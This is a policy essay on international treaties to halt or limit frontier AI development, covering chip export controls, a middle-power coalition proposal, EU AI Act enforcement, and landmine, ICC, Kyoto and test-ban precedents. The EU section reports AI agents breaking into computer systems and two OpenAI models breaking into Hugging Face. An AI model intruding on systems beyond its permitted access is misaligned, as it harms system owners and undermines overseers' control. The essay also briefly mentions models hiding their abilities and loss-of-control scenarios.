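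A treaty could make the controls steadier. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment or memory that China needs, and as members they would have a duty to withhold these supplies. The US Senate is considering a bill to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, but a treaty would achieve this by consent. A treaty might also change the apparent purpose of the controls. The January rule justifies them by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", a goal no Chinese government will support. If the United States had stopped its own training, it could at least argue that it was asking China to accept the same limit.

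### China in, the United States out

If China joined a treaty and the United States did not, the weaker competitor would be the one holding back. China's best means of pressure is probably rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and industrial machinery. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. It restricted exports in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October, which it suspended after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Trump also allowed H200 sales after that meeting, but Nvidia had lobbied for them, so it is hard to tell how much China's pressure contributed.

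The threat did not stop the United States from tightening its chip rules this November, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. Their talks in Shenzhen left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, as Ng reported, and produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China also needs this leverage for other things. If it cut off rare earths to force the United States into an AI treaty, it would risk the trade truce that the threat has helped it get. The longer it used the threat, the more other countries would spend on their own mines and refineries.

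Access to its market gives China less leverage than it used to. American technology executives were expected to ask for better treatment in China during the Shenzhen meetings, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), so some of them still want that access. But Nvidia has already left licensed sales to China out of its financial forecasts. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two Chinese firms were set to dominate the market for AI servers. The Chinese government has been steering this business to its own companies, so it can hardly threaten to take it away from American ones.

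Chinese open-weight models limit what American companies can charge, because customers can use a free model that is nearly as good. A treaty that restrained Chinese developers would gradually remove this limit, since existing models would stay available but soon be out of date. The Security Council could not force the United States or China to join, because each can veto enforcement action against itself.

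China would probably have little reason to agree to stop while it was behind. In the case worked out above, the follower would pause while the leader kept racing only if a catastrophe were more than 16 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the main danger comes from American laboratories, a Chinese halt would do little to protect China from it. A Chinese government that believed in the danger would have more reason to press for American restraint than to halt alone, and its own halt is the main thing it has to offer in exchange.

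China might accept a treaty that demanded less of it. Members could set the limit on training runs above what Chinese companies can manage with their current chips. China would then give up nothing until it had many more chips, and in the meantime it could gain some prestige by presenting itself as the responsible power. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Xi had already gained more than Trump from this year's three summits. China similarly gave up little when it promised in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, because it had a tiny arsenal and little prospect of gaining from a first strike.

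A treaty that China joined without the United States could still be useful if it covered China's open-weight models. It could require developers to test these models for dangerous abilities before publishing them and to withhold any that fail, which would reduce misuse everywhere, including in the United States. China could adopt this rule without stopping research, but its companies would lose some of the popularity that free models have brought them. Beijing would have to decide whether to accept that loss.

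A full Chinese halt might also change American policy. With a gap of 0.2 in Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is sure the follower has paused does better by pausing too, whatever the value of C. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 88% to 97%, but 15% of those wins would end in catastrophe. A Chinese halt would also greatly weaken House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection that a moratorium would lose the race to China. However, the United States would have to be sure that China had stopped, and as a non-member it would have no right to inspect Chinese data centres. American companies would also still be competing with one another.

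The country that stops might also attack the one that continues. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country is less likely to attack a rival's project if it thinks it can still win the race. If China had stopped, it could no longer hope to win. If the United States then came close to superintelligence, China could accept the result, leave the treaty or try to sabotage the American project. They cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The same danger would exist if the United States stopped and China overtook it.

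### What each would achieve and how long it could last

The table compares full halts. Its risk figures come from the worked case with a clear leader, in which the United States leads and the risk is 15% if both countries race.

| | United States in, China out | China in, United States out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| How long the halt could last | Four to nine months, or up to about 18 if chip controls halve China's speed | No clear limit, but China falls about a month further behind every month |
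| Main benefit | Time for safety research while the most capable laboratories are stopped | Fewer powerful open-weight models, and a weaker case for an American race |
| Likely reason for leaving | China is about to catch up | The American lead looks like a military threat |

An American halt would do more good than a Chinese one but would probably end sooner. People could also foresee when it would end, which might do harm. American developers who expected the halt to end within a year would keep their teams together and their data centres ready, and Chinese developers would know how long they had to catch up. The time gained would be valuable mainly if researchers used it to solve a particular problem, such as how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. An American lead is unlikely to last the decades that MIRI thinks a full solution could take.

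A Chinese halt would have no such deadline, because China has no lead to lose. But the halt would become harder to defend at home as the American lead grew, and Beijing would be most tempted to leave just as American systems became most dangerous. A treaty with a high limit would be easier for China to keep until it had enough chips to exceed the limit.

Either power could stay much longer in a treaty that required less than a halt. If the United States required safety tests that delayed each new model by two weeks, and its companies released one every three months, it would lose at most about two months of its lead each year. The loss would be smaller if developers kept working on the next model during the tests. The United States could accept this for several years if chip controls kept China from moving faster. The treaty would survive even if China later caught up, since companies can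 test their models whether or not they are ahead.

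## If neither joins: whether other states could make them

A treaty without the United States or China would bind only countries that train almost no frontier models, so the members' own restraint would achieve little. To achieve more, they would have to change what the two powers do. They have some means of trying, because American and Chinese developers need foreign machines, chips, memory and customers.

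### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, have designed a treaty that middle powers would start without either superpower's consent. Members would adopt a separate framework for inspecting chips and training runs, such as articles IV to IX of the MIRI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. The new treaty sets out how members would push all other states into that framework.

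*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, explains why a middle power might want this. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race then ends when one state can overpower all the others, when somebody loses control of a system, or when a state that sees itself losing starts a war. A middle power can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. It could ally with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". But even if its ally won and kept control of the technology, the smaller country would have no protection against the ally. The argument assumes that AI will automate its own research. If progress stalls before then, the paper considers the future much harder to predict.

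Under the proposed treaty, members would comprehensively control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. ASML could no longer freely ship machines to a chip factory in Arizona, and TSMC could no longer freely make chips for Nvidia. A German company might lose the American or Chinese model its products are built on. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as precedents for restricting trade with outsiders.

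Further penalties would depend on what an outsider did. The treaty would set a series of limits on AI research and attach a penalty to each, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. An outsider would know in advance the penalty for crossing each limit. All members would impose it together, so any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of on one exposed country. According to the proposal, members could also treat the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and invoke a right of self-defence.

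The treaty would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without bearing the cost of a trade war, and could see who else was willing. The coalition is then meant to attract more members as it grows, because each new signature would raise the cost of staying outside. Eventually, either superpower could seriously damage its rival by joining first and leaving it isolated.

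They stress that this has to happen early. A government that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and then even complete isolation might not stop it.

### Who would have to sign

According to the World Bank, world GDP was about $111 trillion in 2024 and world population about 8.1 billion. The signatories would therefore together need a GDP of about $22 trillion and 1.6 billion people. The table gives approximate shares for some possible coalitions, with GDP at market exchange rates.

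| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same group and India | 33% | 27% |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 33% | 21% |
| The EU and India alone | 21% | 23% |

The rich democracies easily meet the GDP requirement but have less than half the required population. India alone would make up the difference. Without it, they would need several other very large countries, and each would want something in return, most likely technology or money.

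A treaty that pressed the United States and China to stop as well would avoid India's complaint about the NPT. But to join, India would have to give up the best available models, and possibly a good deal of trade with the United States, over a danger its leaders may not consider urgent.

The threshold also measures the wrong thing for a treaty that relies on chips. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force without Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Taiwan has about 0.3% of the world's people and less than 1% of its GDP, yet it makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so drafters would need an arrangement like the one that lets it belong to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory. Drafters could replace the threshold with a list of the states whose factories matter, but each of those states could then stop the treaty from entering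 into force.

Even if the EU signed a treaty, the Dutch government would still have to stop ASML's shipments. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that export controls are mainly a national matter under EU law.

### What the Dutch monopoly has been worth

On paper, no middle power has a better position than the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan examined how much leverage this gave the Dutch by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted ASML to stop selling China its immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips.

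Some of the record looks like evidence of Dutch bargaining power. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before asking its allies to follow, which a senior American official called a down payment. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and Dutch controls followed in June. The Dutch still licensed ASML to keep shipping for some months after that. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

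The interviews suggest a less flattering explanation. The two governments had settled the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington noticed how much ASML was shipping. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over some less advanced Dutch machines too, and the Netherlands brought its rules into line eleven months later. When Dylan asked why Washington had not used the still stronger measures available to it from the start, officials mostly talked about the value of alliances, and none of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

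This is good evidence of how Washington saw the Dutch, but weaker evidence of what a real threat would do. The Dutch government never threatened to cut off anyone's supplies, and the talks were about sales to China, which the Americans already wanted to stop. A coalition that stopped supplying American chipmakers would be new.

Dylan thinks a middle power has real leverage only if it controls something the larger power cannot easily replace, would lose less than the larger power from a cut-off, and could survive the larger power's response. The Netherlands meets the first condition and probably fails the other two. ASML earned more than €32 billion in 2025, by Casteels's figures, with less than 1% of it from Europe. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the American think tank CSIS, puts China's share at 27% and the American share at about 16%. If ASML stopped selling to both, it would lose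 roughly €14 billion a year. It would lose more if its Taiwanese and South Korean customers could no longer sell chips to American companies and stopped expanding.

### American parts and American law

ASML's most advanced machines also depend on the United States. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego develops and builds their light source. ASML makes the machines under an American government licence and relies on chips that American companies design with American software.

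These connections mean that the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington controls some goods made abroad with American technology or software, can apply to the machines. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, traces the rule to 1959. Until 2019 it covered mainly military goods and satellites and caused little controversy. Since then Washington has used it much more widely, including on chipmaking equipment.

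If the Dutch government stopped ASML's deliveries to factories that supply American companies, an export control alone would not restart those deliveries, because it can forbid sales but not require them. Washington could respond by withholding the light sources, which would leave ASML unable to build its most advanced machines for any customer. Dylan calls the likely result mutually assured destruction at best, even without considering what the United States could do through finance or security.

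Congress is considering a more aggressive use of the rule. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to copy American controls on China. If they did not, according to Casteels, Washington would extend its jurisdiction to any machine with even one American component or piece of software. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

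The Dutch government opposes the bill, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* reported in late November. Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, according to the Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026), while Congress is still negotiating the text. So the Netherlands can resist Washington, at least for a while. But it is resisting to protect its sales to China, and the coalition would ask it to give up both those sales and its sales to the United States.

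### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan could do the most damage in the shortest time. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep working until they ran short of parts and servicing. If TSMC stopped making chips for American designers, most of the supply of new AI chips would end within months. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese attack, so its government would be using its best asset against the country most likely to defend it. TSMC's plants in Arizona would also remain under American jurisdiction.

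Memory chips give South Korea a strong position this year because demand far exceeds supply. CSIS expected data centres to take 70% of all memory chips in 2026, and prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter. The American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory but could not quickly replace SK Hynix and Samsung. But South Korea is vulnerable to both the United States and China. American troops help defend it against North Korea, and SK Hynix and Samsung have factories in China that need temporary Chinese waivers to import foreign DUV machines.

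Japan supplies wafers, materials and production equipment, and Nikon and Canon make some lithography machines. Japan also wants to build its own AI. Noetra, a Japanese project to train models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Brookings notes will leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. If Japan withheld its exports from the United States, it would be cutting off its main military ally and a supplier it was counting on.

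China has leverage over these countries too. When the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, partly because of American pressure, China retaliated, and the disruption stopped car production as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico. That dispute was over simple chips that are not used in AI data centres, so a coalition would have to expect far worse disruption if it embargoed China's whole AI industry.

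Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, writing in the online magazine Persuasion, describe the chip supply chain as unusually narrow and controlled by Western countries and like-minded democracies. That is true, but the most powerful of those democracies is the United States. In pressing China, the coalition would mostly reinforce controls that Washington already wants, whereas pressing the United States would mean doing without American technology, protection and trade. The pressure would therefore work better on China, even though a Chinese halt would reduce the risk less than an American one.

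The offer meant to bring in China first has the same problem. China might well consider joining a coalition that could sell it ASML's machines, even if it could use them only in monitored factories. But the United States could forbid the sale as long as the machines contained American technology.

A successful embargo would also leave American companies with every chip they already had, and better algorithms would let them do more with those chips each year. The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could only delay a superpower, which would probably build its own supply chain within a few years. The embargo would have to persuade Washington before then.

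### Defection and the lack of a way out

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and middle powers, gives the proposal some credit. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it "admirably honest" about what it would take for outsiders to stop superintelligence. He also thinks no group of governments would agree to it, because it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". (He argues, too, that such campaigns damage the cause of AI safety.)

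Each member of such a coalition would have a reason to defect. Suppose eleven countries stop supplying American companies, and then one quietly resumes. That country keeps its American market, may get better access to American models, and still benefits if the other ten succeed. Every member can make the same calculation and knows that the others can too.

One member breaking ranks would be less damaging to a chip embargo than to an ordinary one. If one of a dozen oil exporters defected, the buyer could turn to it. But an advanced chip needs a Dutch machine and, for now, usually a Taiwanese factory. If South Korea defected, its memory chips would be of little use without processors. Washington would have to win over every supplier it could not replace, and any one of them could go on blocking it. But there are very few such suppliers, so Washington would know which governments to pressure,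 and the last to hold out would face all the retaliation alone.

Leicht uses "no off-ramps" to mean that governments could not easily back down. Penalties that follow automatically from each breach are more frightening, but they leave members less room to negotiate. If Washington offered strict safety testing instead of a halt, some members would want to accept and others would want to impose the next penalty. A government that paused the sanctions would be breaking the treaty. Drafters could let members suspend penalties by a majority vote, but Washington would then know exactly how many votes it needed to stop them.

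Washington already prefers to deal with allies separately. Brookings suggests it might respond even to a much milder coalition of middle powers than this one with conditions on chip licences, tighter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, and pressure through security ties. It has also begun to discourage rival groupings. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In August a draft State Department letter warned 35 partner countries against joining groupings that conflict with Pax Silica. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Pax Silica* that Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by also joining China's new AI organisation. The draft refers only to "duplicative initiatives" and never names China, and Brookings thinks the phrase could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. Reuters, which revealed the letter,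 could not establish whether Washington would send it.

Such pressure does not always work. Bond University's *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* reports that Trump threatened the Netherlands and other countries with higher tariffs for opposing his plan to annex Greenland, then backed away. But those countries were defending an ally's territory. To resist pressure over AI, they would have to be as united over a danger that many of their own ministers doubt.

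Replying to objections like these, one of the proposal's authors agreed that the first version offered no solution if Washington pressed members one by one, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. Penalties might deter a small member with few allies, but they would do less to keep a country that could return to the American market and American protection.

The author's main reply is that Washington could hardly use trade to bribe leaders who were convinced that even the best outcome of an American race would end their country's independence. That is probably right, but it means a dozen governments would have to change their minds before any of the proposal's mechanisms could work. In response to the objection that a superpower close to success would accept the economic damage, the author argues that the harshest sanctions might still slow its programme and give members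 time to prepare stronger measures.

### Using the same leverage to get access

In June 2026 middle powers learned how easily they could lose access to American AI. Anthropic had extended its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended Mythos and a more limited model, Fable, for everyone. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks.

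Most of the proposals that followed were about how to keep access, and many relied on the same machines and chips. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out one such plan. It argues that the United States needs middle powers' help to beat China, and that they should give it in return for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. It also recommends that they build data centres with American developers, buy stakes in them, and use their models so widely that a cut-off would hurt the developers too.

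Middle powers would back these offers with a threat to supply China instead if Washington refused. The essay admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. American jurisdiction over ASML's machines would also make the threat hard to carry out. If middle powers feared that Washington would break the bargain once it had superintelligence, they could demand kill switches on American data centres.

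At a later stage, middle powers would demand that any superintelligence be unable to help its owner subjugate them. That guarantee would be reliable only if the American government could not retrain or replace the system. The essay concedes that this might seem insane to the United States and would be very hard for outsiders to verify.

Asking for access is much easier than asking for a halt. American companies want foreign customers, so some of the most influential people in Washington would be on the middle powers' side. A government can also proceed in small steps, asking for better terms, accepting part of what it wanted and coming back later, without having declared an embargo. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues for pooling Dutch machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment and other countries' strengths to bargain for access, as a cheaper first step than a $500 billion effort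 to build a frontier laboratory outside the United States. guywj concedes that Washington might still break up the group by dealing with its members one at a time.

A state could hardly pursue both access and a halt. The Conjecture and ControlAI treaty would restrict American AI services, while Forethought would have middle powers adopt them as fast as possible. A country with billions invested in American developers would lose money if they stopped. Each new data centre and chip delivery would also speed up the race that the treaty was meant to end. A government that threatened an embargo over superintelligence would then have trouble negotiating for early access to it.

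It might try to do one after the other. Forethought's plan includes demanding a pause if the United States seems headed for total dominance, and the coalition that guywj describes could later serve a different purpose. But Forethought warns that middle powers will lose leverage the longer they wait, and by the time they act, their hospitals and armies might depend on the models they wanted to stop.

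Access is easier to combine with safety rules than with a halt to development. The same suppliers could make continued cooperation conditional on test results, prompt reports of serious incidents and a say in how developers test models. Washington and the companies could grant all of this without stopping development, and a buyer has good reason to want it anyway.

### European market rules

The European Union already demands something of this kind without threatening to withhold chips. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office can now demand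 documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office began using these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 developers, and some concerned the safety of the most advanced models while others concerned copyright (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). In September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control and said the Commission could in extreme cases withdraw or recall them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the use of this threat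 in response to specific incidents as new.

Requesting documents is a much weaker step than ordering a recall. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, says a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU has also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

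Leicht doubts that Brussels will ever enforce the law in ways that hurt developers. He considers the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice effective, but expects a developer that finds some rule too annoying to ask the American government for help. The June cut-off strengthens his argument. European governments had just spent three weeks worrying about losing American models, and a recall would take one away from their own companies. The Commission could probably recall one developer's model while others were selling something similar, but this would be much harder if one company had a large lead.

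The law can also affect what happens outside Europe, though researchers disagree about how much, as Schwab and colleagues summarise. When the EU tightened its data-protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems once and used them everywhere. Some researchers argue that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model in every country and write extra documents for Europe at little cost. Others respond that the measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a company that has to train a model differently to make it safe is unlikely to pay for a second version for everyone else.

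Even rigorous enforcement would leave a large gap. The rules apply mainly when a company offers a model in Europe, so a developer could keep its most dangerous system for its own research, or for the American military, and sell Europeans a weaker one. The Commission also cannot recall an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Market rules are therefore a poor way to prevent superintelligence, though they work better for improving the products people use.

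Evaluation requirements would work better if more countries had them. Of the 20 middle-power jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. If the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia adopted the same requirement by treaty, a developer that refused would risk losing customers in economies with about 30% of world GDP. Members could recognise one another's tests, which would save developers money and give them a reason to cooperate. Washington could still threaten each government separately, but a testing requirement would be easier to defend under pressure than an embargo, because American companies would only have to show that their products had passed a test.

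## What treaties have achieved without the great powers

Embargoes and market rules would make it more expensive for the United States and China to stay outside an AI treaty. A treaty might also influence them without that pressure, by changing what other governments, soldiers and voters will accept. The political scientist Adam Bower thinks this has happened before. In *Norm development without the great powers* (2012), he argues that a strict treaty that some states have not joined can do more to create a global norm than a weak one that the great powers accept from the start. Brem and Stiles, in *Cooperating without America*, collect other cases of states making rules without American leadership, including on climate change, child soldiers and trade in genetically modified organisms.

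Treaties without the great powers have had very mixed results. Countries have destroyed tens of millions of landmines under one such treaty but have not removed any nuclear warheads under another.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

In the mid-1990s, talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree, including the heaviest users. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, avoided this requirement in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, China and Russia have never joined.

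Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy their stocks of antipersonnel mines within four years. By late 2025, 94 of them had finished, destroying more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a yearly survey by the campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize for promoting the ban. More than 50 countries once made these mines. Landmine Monitor still lists 12 as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. So many governments probably would not have destroyed usable weapons within a few years of each other if no treaty had required it.

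The effect on casualties is less clear. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, counting only recorded cases. The trend then reversed, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a total of 6,929 for 2025, or 19 a day. Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members of the treaty. Mines made by armed groups caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, compared with 1,540 from factory-made antipersonnel mines.

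The treaty doesn't explain all of the earlier fall either, since several wars had ended. *Landmine Regimes*, a thesis on the two main landmine agreements, notes how little anyone knows about their effectiveness. A ban by itself also doesn't remove mines already in the ground. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), while mines and unexploded shells may contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine alone.

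American conduct is the best evidence that the landmine treaty influenced a country that had not joined it. Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path* reported in 2014 that the United States had used antipersonnel mines only once since 1991, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, and had made none since 1997, though it still had about three million in stock. The article attributes this restraint partly to the stigma the treaty had created and partly to America's allies, most of which were members and therefore could not help anyone else use the mines. An American commander who laid them during a joint operation could have put British or German troops in legal difficulty.

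Official American policy was less steady. The Stimson Center, a think tank, has counted seven American landmine policies since 1996. Clinton planned to join the treaty by 2006, George W. Bush dropped that goal, and Obama revived it in 2014. Trump allowed production and use again in 2020. Biden reversed most of this in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024 despite a moratorium on exports in place since 1992.

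In December 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, cancelled Biden's limits on landmines, which its memo describes as a "force multiplier". Commanders may now use them anywhere in the world. But the memo keeps an older commitment not to use mines that stay dangerous indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. The memo says this is stricter in some respects than the landmine rules the United States has accepted.

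Three months later, American forces apparently scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) published an expert identification of one. The treaty doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines, but the same system can also scatter antipersonnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon whether US forces had used any (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026). TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the available images showed no sign of antipersonnel mines. Some American restraint may therefore have survived the change of policy.

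Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all near Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty. They are the first countries to do so, and Poland's exit took effect last, on 20 February 2026. Three other countries have joined recently, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the membership at 162. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, which the Ukrainian government says gives the aggressor an asymmetric advantage.

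Unlike its neighbours, Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa landmine treaty, because a member at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when it mattered most. But this rule also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave early, and an AI treaty with a similar rule could lose members as soon as a crisis seemed likely.

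### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other atrocities when national courts fail to. It began work in 2002, and its roughly 125 members do not include the United States, China, Russia or India. Even so, it can try those countries' citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. Members of an AI treaty could similarly agree to prosecute those responsible when a foreign AI system causes harm on their territory, though they would have to arrest the accused or have them handed over.

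The court has often failed to do that. At the end of 2025 only nine people stood convicted of the main crimes it tries, all of them members or leaders of African armed groups. It issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024. The warrants have made travel harder for both men. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which is a member of the court, but Mongolia, also a member, received him the following year without arresting him. The court did get custody of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, in March 2025.

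There is some evidence that the International Criminal Court deters the killing of civilians. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons concluded in 2016 that it could deter some governments, and those rebel groups that want to appear legitimate. Such studies have difficulty separating the court's effect from existing differences between the governments that choose to join it and those that don't.

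The United States has helped the International Criminal Court and also attacked it. It voted in the Security Council to refer Libya to the court in 2011 and helped deliver two suspects. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions, mainly over the court's case against Israeli leaders. By the end of the year the sanctions covered eight judges and three prosecutors. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, has described how American companies closed his accounts. An AI inspectorate that relied on American software and cloud services could be just as vulnerable to sanctions.

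In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower finds that the International Criminal Court has influenced states that haven't joined it less than the mine ban treaty has influenced those outside it. Birdsall's (2018) review of the book reports two of Bower's explanations: the court intrudes further on what states regard as their own affairs, and it needs more of their resources to function, so powerful states have more ways to obstruct it.

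### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol limited neither American nor Chinese emissions. Agreed in 1997, it required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China joined as a developing country, so it had no target. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement of this kind, and President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. American critics complained that Kyoto would give China an advantage, and American opponents of an AI moratorium now make much the same complaint.

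Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully took part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period had complied, nine of them only by buying credits from abroad. Canada, which was on course to miss its target, had withdrawn. But much of the fall in emissions came from the 2008 recession and from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of which happened before the protocol existed.

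In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to isolate the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions. Countries that accepted targets may have been greener to begin with, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a target, because governments that join one such treaty tend to join others, and the court has no obvious effect on emissions.

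"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but left its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making its imports, about the same. If this is right, leakage, the shift of emissions to other countries, cancelled the whole benefit. Most earlier forecasts put leakage much lower, at 5 to 20% of the members' reductions. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as many countries were ratifying Kyoto, and it's hard to be sure that the method fully separates the effects of the two events.

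Japan and Russia refused targets for Kyoto's second period, and the targets other countries accepted did not take legal effect until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country choose its own target. That brought in both the United States and China, although the United States left again in January 2026. Kyoto's most lasting result may be the European carbon market, which the EU set up partly to meet its Kyoto target and still uses.

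### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 tests by 1996. Since then, only India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (six times between 2006 and 2017) have openly tested nuclear weapons.

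Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. More than 300 stations and laboratories around the world monitor vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests, although North Korea never signed the treaty. So states can build a verification system before a treaty is in force and use it to monitor a country that hasn't consented.

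The treaty probably did not cause the great powers to stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The United States had little to gain from more tests after conducting over a thousand, and its laboratories now check warheads with supercomputers and small experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. China had carried out only 45 tests, so it had more to learn from another series. It has not openly resumed testing, and this is somewhat better evidence than American restraint that the treaty made testing more politically damaging.

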